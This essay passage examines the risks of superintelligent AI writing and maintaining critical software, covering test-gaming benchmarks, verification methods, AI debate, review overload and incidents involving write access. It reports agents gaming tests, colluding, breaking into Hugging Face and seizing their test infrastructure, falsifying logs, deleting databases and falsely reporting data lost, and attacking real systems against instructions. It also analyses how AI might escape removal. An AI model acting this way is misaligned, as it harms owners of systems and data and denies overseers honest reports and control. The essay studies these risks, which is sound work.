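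Some aims are exceptions, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of using as few resources as possible. An agent with a one-hour job that nobody is likely to interrupt would also gain very little by resisting. The argument applies best to a system that compares the long-term results of its actions and gives little weight to anything except its aim. Today's models don't clearly work that way, and we can only guess whether a superintelligence would. Still, in July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored, so an agent can seek access nobody gave it even when it is only trying to score well.

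### Whether a more capable system would do better

Optimists think a superintelligence would understand people too well to make such mistakes. It could foresee the trouble over the two coffees, and would ask the bank about such cases before writing any code. It would also have less need to take shortcuts, because it could do most jobs properly.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found some support for this. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks with two sets of tests. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as joining two tables in a database or grouping the rows. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. The measure of reward hacking was the difference between the pass rates:

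gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but models with higher general ability tended to have smaller gaps. An agent that tries honestly but fails to make the parts work together also has a large gap, so stronger models may simply be better programmers. The clearest case of cheating was a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

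The gap also grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. People would presumably ask a superintelligence for much larger programs than these.

On the pessimistic view, a system can know what people want and still not do it. Even with explicit instructions to stop when a test contradicted the request, GPT-5 cheated on more than half the tasks with such tests. Better understanding would not have helped much if training had taught it to put passing the tests first. A more capable system can also find more ways to pass, including ways its developers can't detect and therefore can't penalise. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more.

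Current trends don't settle the matter, because the differences between developers are at least as large as any effect of ability. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, while OpenAI's models improved less. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 and a rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though that model also came from an earlier generation. Gui's results for Claude Opus 4.8 are consistent with this. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, which was newer than any of these except perhaps some of Gui's other models, had the highest rate METR detected. Developers can apparently reduce the behaviour a good deal without making their models weaker. None of these studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model.

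A falling rate could also mean that models are hiding their shortcuts better. When Zhong and colleagues asked other AI models to spot known cheating, the monitors caught 86–89% of it in short puzzles but only 42–65% in larger projects. In one case, an agent justified a violation as necessary for older software, and the monitor accepted this explanation. METR found the obvious misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, particularly since OpenAI had reported that Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Outside testers need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model is misbehaving less or hiding it better.

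If shortcuts mostly appear when honest work stalls, as in Gui's tests, a superintelligence would have no reason to special-case the bank's 40 orders. It would be most likely to use shortcuts on tasks near the limit of its ability, where people would be least likely to notice.

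## Whether people can check code they could not have written

People might still catch such shortcuts, because checking work is often easier than producing it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product, finding the primes is practically impossible. But anyone given the primes can confirm the answer in a split second by multiplying them.

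Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram. A team of engineers may need years to write its code, but anyone can quickly check whether the site works. If all software were this easy to check, people could safely use programs that only a superintelligence could have written.

A visitor to a website can see whether a photo appears, but not whether the site leaks passwords or will fail when a million people log in at once. Automatic tests have similar gaps. Roychoudhury (2025), in *Agentic AI for Software*, warns that a machine-generated patch can pass the tests it was built to pass and still fail most others.

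### Freivalds' test

For a few tasks, checking an answer takes little computation and is almost certain to catch any mistake. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed this for matrix multiplication in 1977. Suppose a superintelligence multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, by a method nobody understands, and returns the answer C. A person can check C as follows.

1. Pick a list r of n random numbers, each 0 or 1.
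2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two resulting lists differ, C is wrong. If they agree, repeat with a new r.

Multiplying an n × n matrix by a list of n numbers takes n² multiplications. Each check does this at most three times, so it takes at most 3n² multiplications. The schoolbook method of multiplying the matrices takes n³. For n = 10,000, that is 10^12 multiplications, while 20 checks take about 6 × 10^9, roughly 170 times fewer.

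A wrong answer passes each check at most half the time. Suppose C has a mistake in row i and column j, and all the numbers in r except the jth have already been chosen. Changing the jth number from 0 to 1 changes the total error in row i by the size of that mistake, so the total can't be zero in both cases. At least one of the two equally likely choices exposes the error. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2^20 chance of passing 20 checks, which is less than one in a million.

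This works even against a superintelligence that is trying to cheat, as long as it can't predict r. If it knew the random numbers in advance, it could choose mistakes that cancel out.

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan extended the idea to what they called program checking. A program checker tests each answer as the program produces it, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. Not counting those runs, the checker must take much less time than the program, so it can't just recompute the answer.

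For example, suppose a program reports that two computer networks have different layouts, meaning that no renaming of the machines would make them identical. The checker secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles the machine names and asks the program which network it came from. If the layouts differ, a correct program always answers correctly. If they are the same, the scrambled copy could have come from either network, so the program is right only half the time. A false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds of this test.

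Most software has no program checker because somebody would first have to define the right answer mathematically, as with machine-checked proofs. A program checker also checks only a program's answers, so it would not detect that a payment program was sending customers' data to a stranger.

### The dispute of 2022

Three researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagreed in 2022 about how well people could evaluate the work of a much more capable system. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that people can't tell by inspecting such a system's output whether its consequences will be good, because it takes effect in a world they only partly understand.

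In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) replied that this was overconfident. He accepted that powerful AI systems have a good chance of disempowering humanity, but argued that in almost every field of research and engineering, people can recognise good work far more easily than they can produce it. He thought this was true of software if the checker can use the program, get a clear explanation of it and have the author write good tests.

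John Wentworth objected that a producer can stick to easy cases, while a checker has to handle whatever it is given. For example, anyone can write a program that stops, but there is no method for determining whether any given program will stop. He also pointed out that a customer who receives a large piece of C code from a contractor may not know which questions to ask about it.

Christiano answered that the customer can send back any program that isn't obviously right. Many websites already do something similar by making users format their comments in a simple language instead of HTML, the language of web pages, because harmful HTML is hard to recognise. With a superintelligence, this policy might mean rejecting the most valuable programs because people can't follow them.

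The bank's duplicate-payment fault supports both men's views. A reviewer could study the code for a day without noticing that two servers might look in the table at the same moment, but could confirm that possibility in a minute if someone suggested it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but would have a much easier time judging bugs that another AI system pointed out.

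Christiano asked for an example of a security flaw that is still hard to confirm after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such flaws if they existed, so the lack of examples is weak evidence. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaved, provides some evidence for Christiano's view. Its best entries were hard to see through but understandable once explained. But they were short programs written by humans, so we can learn little from them about the tricks a superintelligence might devise.

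Confirming that a reported flaw is real also doesn't show that the program has no others. If an AI reviewer reports no flaws, the program may be sound, or the reviewer may have missed a flaw or found one and not reported it.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for software than for, say, a plan to reform an economy, because people can test a program repeatedly on an isolated computer before using it. But a program can behave well in every test and badly later. Microsoft's July fix did so by accident for more than three months, and a program designed to deceive could misbehave only under conditions that the testers never create. Christiano is probably right that AI help would make checking much easier, but Wentworth's objection is still strong for critical software, where one missed flaw can cause serious harm.

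### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges which has made the better case. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

Suppose one system claims that a payment program of 500,000 lines never makes the same payment twice. It divides the program in half and states what each half must guarantee. The judge checks that the two guarantees together would support the claim. The opponent then chooses the half that it thinks breaks its guarantee, and the first system divides that half in the same way. After 19 rounds, they are arguing about a single line, which the judge can read.

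In theory, if both systems argue perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks will reach the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could handle only problems in the class NP, whose answers have short proofs.

Real systems won't argue perfectly. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, which has so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the false one. The opponent may detect that the payment program is faulty but lose the debate because it can't identify which half contains the fault.

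Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as a remedy in 2025. One system breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The researchers proved that an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent, if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Large programs may not meet this condition. If each of 500,000 lines has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, the program has a 39% chance of containing a fault. If the chance per line is one in 100,000, the program's chance is over 99%.

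Experiments with debate are encouraging but limited. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate again helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed on tasks where both had the same information. Code review is usually more like those tasks, because the reviewer can see the whole program but doesn't have enough time or skill to understand it.

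In 2024, OpenAI tested a simpler arrangement on code, in which a single model wrote critiques of programs. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols such as debate in its production work.

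### Thompson's lecture and Wheeler's reply

Even a reviewer who understood every line of a program's source code might not know what the program would do, because the processor runs machine code that a compiler makes from the source. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, concluded in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading source code can't establish trust in a program built with untrusted tools. Reading the compiler's source code doesn't remove the problem, because another compiler had to build that compiler.

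David A. Wheeler worked out a reply in the 2000s, which uses a second, independent compiler.

1. Use the second compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source code. This gives a new version, which should do the same job even if its machine code looks different.
2. Use the new version to build the suspect compiler from the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces when it builds itself.

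If the source code fully determines the output, the two results should be identical. A match shows that the suspect compiler's machine code corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler has the same hidden fault. Somebody must still read the source code to check whether it does anything malicious.

AI could make this method both easier and less reliable. Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler for under $20,000, so independent compilers may become cheap. But two compilers written by copies of one AI system would not be independent, so a match would prove much less.

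### Too much code to read

AI systems may write more code than people can read long before they write code that people can't understand. The Bun port took 11 days to write and has roughly 535,000 lines. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read it. Fifteen reviewers could finish in about 11 working days, but each would read only a fifteenth of the program and might miss faults in how the parts interact.

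*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double accepted changes per engineer within a year. The study covered about 196,000 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written. The number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

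| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes with no human review grew more than these percentages suggest, because the company was also making more changes. By April 2026 it was making 310 for every 100 it made in early 2025. If the shares apply to this larger volume, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number that people commented on also rose, from about 39 to about 65.

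There was no visible drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss many defects, outages and long-term maintenance problems. The company also had unusually good conditions for using AI, with no limits on spending. Automatic reviewers may have caught mistakes that tired people would have missed, but counting undone changes can't reveal the mistakes that both missed.

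*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written changes submitted to popular public projects, though some maintainers may have read these changes without leaving a comment. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

### What people learn when AI writes the code

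Reviewers also need the skill to recognise mistakes, which programmers have traditionally gained by writing and repairing code themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help interferes with learning this skill. They asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them that lets a program do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could produce the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

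The engineers with AI help scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The engineers with AI help finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

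Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four engineers who left all the work to it averaged 39%, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the engineers chose their own approach, the better scorers may simply have been more curious. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a year later.

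*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on people's understanding of their own programs. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. Students who used the agent built more accurate games in less time but understood them much less well. The agent let students with little background produce games as accurate as those of more skilled students, so the quality of the code no longer showed who understood it.

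In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), experienced developers reported that they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they used AI. They also reported that they stepped through code with a debugger less often, though they spent about as much effort as before on finding and fixing bugs.

Some evidence points the other way. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes an experiment with 151 professional developers in which AI help cut task time by about 31%. Other developers later changed the programs without AI. Those working on AI-assisted programs were not significantly slower than those working on programs written without AI, and their code was no worse. AI-assisted code can therefore be understandable to someone who takes the time to study it, even if its first author learned little. *Toward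 Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cautions that nobody has yet measured whether AI is eroding skills across the whole population.

### When nobody understands the system that fails

Some engineers call the gap between how fast a system changes and how well people understand it "comprehension debt". Several technology executives quoted in Hindustan Times connected it with Microsoft's outage in November 2026. The connection is speculative, because Microsoft has not attributed the outage to AI-written code. But the outage shows how hard a complex system can be to repair, even for the company that built it. Microsoft announced that it had fully resolved the problem, but doing so took hours longer.

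Suppose the bank's payment program, 50,000 lines written by a superintelligence, stops working. The staff could restore last week's version, unless the format of the stored payment records has changed since then. They could look for the fault by reading the program, which would take one person 125 hours at 400 lines an hour. Or they could ask the superintelligence, which would probably find the fault within minutes.

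Most of the time, the bank would be better off than it is today. The danger is in the rare cases when the superintelligence is unavailable, perhaps because it runs on the same failed network, or when the staff suspect that it caused the failure. In the second case, they would have to judge its explanation without understanding the program. They could try the proposed repair on a test system, but if the superintelligence were deceiving them, a repair that restored payments might also do something the test did not reveal.

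The staff would also be out of practice. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem. An automatic system leaves people to deal with the situations it can't handle, but takes away the everyday work that would have prepared them. If the payment program failed only once in ten years, many of the staff would never have seen it fail.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits at AI companies to detect this loss of understanding before a failure. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would not be allowed to use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a quarter of all work fell short of this standard, 17 audits of randomly chosen work would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If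 only 5% fell short, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

Nobody has tested how well such audits work, and the programs that a superintelligence is most useful for would have the most trouble passing them. If no human could understand a program even after months of study, the company would have to do without it or ask for a simpler version, which might be slower or less capable.

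## What write access to critical software adds to the risk

A program that nobody understands does no harm until somebody runs it. If an agent can only propose code, a person decides whether to run it. Write access to live systems lets the agent make changes without that decision, so its mistakes take effect before anyone has approved the changes.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could attack simulated networks. According to AISI, the agents, which had internet access, took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent offered malicious code to a software project, whose human maintainer refused it. With write access to that project, the agent would not have needed the maintainer's consent, and everyone who installed the next version would have received the code.

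The harm a bad change can do depends on how many systems it reaches, how fast it spreads and whether people can undo it. It also depends on whether the agent making the change can alter its own permissions or records, and on who gives the agent orders. Human developers with broad write access have already shown how much the first three factors matter.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs with the highest privileges in Windows, so a fault there can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends out small configuration files that tell the software what to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released one at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to collect data on possible new kinds of attack.

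The file made the software read beyond the end of its data, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker should have rejected the file, but the checker had a bug, according to TechTarget. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from March.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million devices by then. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that these were under 1% of all Windows machines but included many in hospitals and airlines. The crashes averaged about 109,000 a minute. At that rate, noticing the fault and withdrawing the file after 10 minutes would have limited the damage to about 1.1 million machines.

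Withdrawing the file did little for machines that had already crashed, since many could not run long enough to download the fix. Somebody often had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online on the evening of 29 July, more than ten days later.

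A superintelligence maintaining the same software might make such a mistake far less often, but each mistake would reach just as many machines. The crash also had the advantage that everybody noticed it at once. A fault that crashes nothing can stay in place for months, as Microsoft's gateway fix did before the outages of November 2026.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission, but the instruction didn't remove its write access to the live database. The agent deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's recovery function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, its false report could have done more lasting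 damage than the deletion.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that in April 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single request, which took 9 seconds. The agent had been working in staging, a separate environment for testing, but it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file that also worked on the live system. Railway, the hosting company, didn't ask for confirmation before deleting the data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS had no easy way to recover the data and resorted to rebuilding what it could by hand.

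Backups kept elsewhere would have helped PocketOS, but they can't undo everything. Suppose an agent at the bank deploys a faulty payment program that sends one payment in a hundred to the wrong account. If the bank handles 1,000 payments a minute and notices after three hours, 1,800 payments have gone to the wrong accounts. Engineers can restore the old program in a minute, but some of the recipients will already have spent the money. Restoring last night's database would make matters worse by also erasing the day's 178,200 correct payments from the bank's records.

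### Control over permissions and records

A bank keeps a list of who is allowed to change each system and a log of who changed it. An agent that can write to the list can give itself any access the list controls. If it can also write to the log, the people who investigate a failure may be reading records the agent has altered.

OpenAI's agents obtained some access of this kind in July 2026 without being granted it. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a given piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were allowed to attack that software from isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had not applied the safeguards of its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some agents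 that got stuck on these looked for a way to cheat.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Most seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

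The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company published the disclosure on 16 July, before it knew who the attacker was. At that point it had found no sign that anyone had altered the public models and datasets. Programmers all over the world download and run these, so a change could have spread far beyond the company. OpenAI adds that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset.

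The agents then went back into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a group of computers that supported the test environments. This gave them control of part of the system that was supposed to contain them. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs. Staff had already seen an agent use the internet without permission in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

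The agents also worked on falsifying their records. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all were small and easy to spot. At least 20% of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had found the answer. The investigators saw no agent manage to rewrite the original transcript. But an agent trying to mislead people could use the same access, and the investigators' conclusions depended on those transcripts.

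### Whose orders the agent follows

An agent receives its orders as text, along with everything else it reads, and has to work out which text has authority. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and the first treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in.

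Authorised people can also give an AI orders that rest on a factual mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models that everything was a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

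| Model | What it did | What the organisations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, in four runs | Credentials, and access to several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and Claude used one security company's credentials to get further in |
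| An unreleased research model | Broke into a company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Anthropic reports unauthorised access but no specific loss |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That fairly describes much of what happened, since the models had been misinformed, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

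AISI later tested whether agents would attack software outside their instructions, in a simulation with OpenAI's blocking safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs are built from, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. AISI warns that a model may behave differently once it suspects a simulation, so we can't infer from these rates how often Astra would do this on the real internet.

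### Access that nobody granted

Later cases suggest that an agent may be able to change more than its official permissions allow. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and read non-public files.

In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and expected to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the network's research section in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time.

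Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

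A bank that only lets a superintelligence suggest code still relies on its own network to enforce that limit. If models available in 2026 can take over a carefully built network for $168, a far more capable system might obtain write access whenever it had a use for it. The agent at PocketOS did not need that skill, because it found a working token in a file it could already read.

### One developer for a thousand organisations

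A superintelligence that wrote excellent software cheaply would probably write it for many organisations. This changes the risk even if the system is no more likely to fail than the developers it replaces.

If a thousand organisations each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure in any year, and the failures are independent, we should expect 10 failures a year. There will be more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, and the chance that all thousand organisations have one in the same year is 1 in 10^2000.

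When one system writes the software for all 1,000 organisations, each still has a 1% risk of failure, and the expected number of failures is still 10. But if they all share the same flaw, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all of them do.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. The usual measure of how much the number of failures varies is its standard deviation, which for n organisations with failure probability p is

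√( n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) )

Here ρ is the correlation between any two organisations' failures, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together.

| Correlation ρ | Expected failures per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

Even a weak correlation makes the number vary ten times as much, because it links every organisation to 999 others.

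A thousand failures do more harm if they happen at once than if they are spread out over time. When only one bank's payments stop, its customers can use another bank, and engineers elsewhere can help with the repair. If 20 repair teams can each restore one organisation a week, they can fix 10 failures within a week, but a thousand at once would take them 50 weeks.

Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of organisations that are down together. Ten failures at separate times then cause 10 units of harm a year. The shared developer has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000², or 1,000,000, units, which averages 10,000 a year. It would have to be 1,000 times as reliable as the separate developers to cause no more harm than they do on average. A superintelligence might well be that reliable, but nobody could confirm this from a few years without a failure. Even with a 1% yearly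 risk of total failure, it would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without one.

Organisations that use separate developers can still suffer failures at the same time, as happened in 2024 when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers at many of them. A superintelligence could even reduce this correlation by writing a different program for each organisation, so that an ordinary coding slip would affect only one. But a blind spot that it brought to every program could still affect them all, and if it caused failures deliberately, it could make them happen at the same time.

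### Whether people could still remove it

The most serious claim about write access is that a misaligned superintelligence could use it to make itself impossible to remove. To remove an agent today, the bank would revoke its permissions, restore the software from before the agent's changes, check that nothing of the agent remained, and carry on without it. The claim that a superintelligence could defeat all of these steps depends on several premises.

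1. The system has aims that it can pursue better by staying in place. Training might produce such aims, for the reasons given earlier, but nobody knows how likely that is.
2. Its access extends to the means of removing it, such as the permission list, the backups and the compilers, as well as to the payment program.
3. It can prepare without anyone noticing in time.
4. People can't manage without it, or think they can't.
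5. No independent way out remains, such as an old system on separate machines, or someone who knows which computers to unplug and has the authority to do it.

If each premise had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the whole claim would have a 3% chance. At 80% each, it would have a 33% chance. These figures are probably too low because the premises are not really independent. A more capable system would find it easier both to hide its preparations and to become indispensable. Still, the claim could fail at several points, and people control some of them, particularly the second and fifth premises.

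The events at OpenAI support part of the argument. Its agents gained administrator access to computers that supported their own test environments, and the security alert came eleven days after their message board was rebuilt. But once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the runs and lock away the model, which had nowhere near enough control to prevent this. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. A more capable system could be harder to catch, though other warnings might come first.

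Dependence alone could keep a system in place, without any sabotage. If C is the cost of removing it, L the loss if it turns out to be misaligned and stays, and p the probability that it is misaligned, removal is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose L is £50 billion. If removal means a week of disrupted payments that costs £1 billion, the bank and its regulator should act once p exceeds 2%. After ten years in which nobody else has maintained the software, removal might cost £10 billion, and they should act only once p exceeds 20%. They would then be tolerating ten times as much suspicion, even though each decision to wait could be reasonable when they made it.

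### Command by a small group

A perfectly obedient superintelligence would avoid much of this danger but create another by giving whoever commanded it control over all the software it could change, and through that software, over a country's payments, communications and power supply.

Today, people who want to misuse such systems need help from many others. Suppose an illegal order to freeze the opposition's bank accounts requires 50 engineers and officials, each of whom has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.5%. In practice they influence each other, so the chance is higher, but a single refusal or call to a journalist may stop the plan. A superintelligence with write access could carry out the order alone.

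*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, traces this danger to AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that somebody builds into a system during development, and small groups' exclusive access to the most capable systems. A secret loyalty would be especially hard to remove if the system also wrote its successors' code, since it could pass the loyalty on to them.

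Training a superintelligence to refuse illegal orders would help, but it partly conflicts with keeping the system removable. A system that refuses orders must judge which ones are legitimate, and it might decide that a shutdown order is illegitimate. Developers could try to train it to accept every shutdown order while refusing harmful commands. If that training worked as intended, a small group could switch the system off but not turn it against others. That would still leave open who may give it ordinary instructions, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

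### Tests, careless permissions and human mistakes

No superintelligence exists, as sceptics point out, so the claims about permanent control should be treated as conjecture. That objection is weaker against the claims about shared failure and deleted data, because neither requires superhuman ability. At PocketOS, a mediocre agent with the wrong credentials deleted data.

They also object that most of these incidents happened in tests, with safeguards off. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, since AISI had given them internet access and disabled the developers' protections. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model was less likely than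 GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in workplace tests.

These are strong reasons not to read the test results as rates for everyday use, but a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for critical software. If a model misbehaved in one run in 20 without safeguards, it would still do so in one in 2,000 with them, and a company that started 100,000 runs a day would see 50 cases daily. OpenAI and Anthropic had also intended to seal off their tests. A developer would presumably test a superintelligence in the same way before releasing it, so a failure of containment during testing is one of the more relevant findings. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

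Both databases were deleted in real use, but careless permissions explain much of what happened. TechSpot reports that Crane blamed Railway's design and the broad credentials more than the model. A human contractor with the same access could also have deleted everything with one wrong command. Better permissions would therefore prevent many accidents, whether a human or an AI does the programming. But companies in a hurry have often granted more access than a job needs, and a very useful agent would give them more reason to do so.

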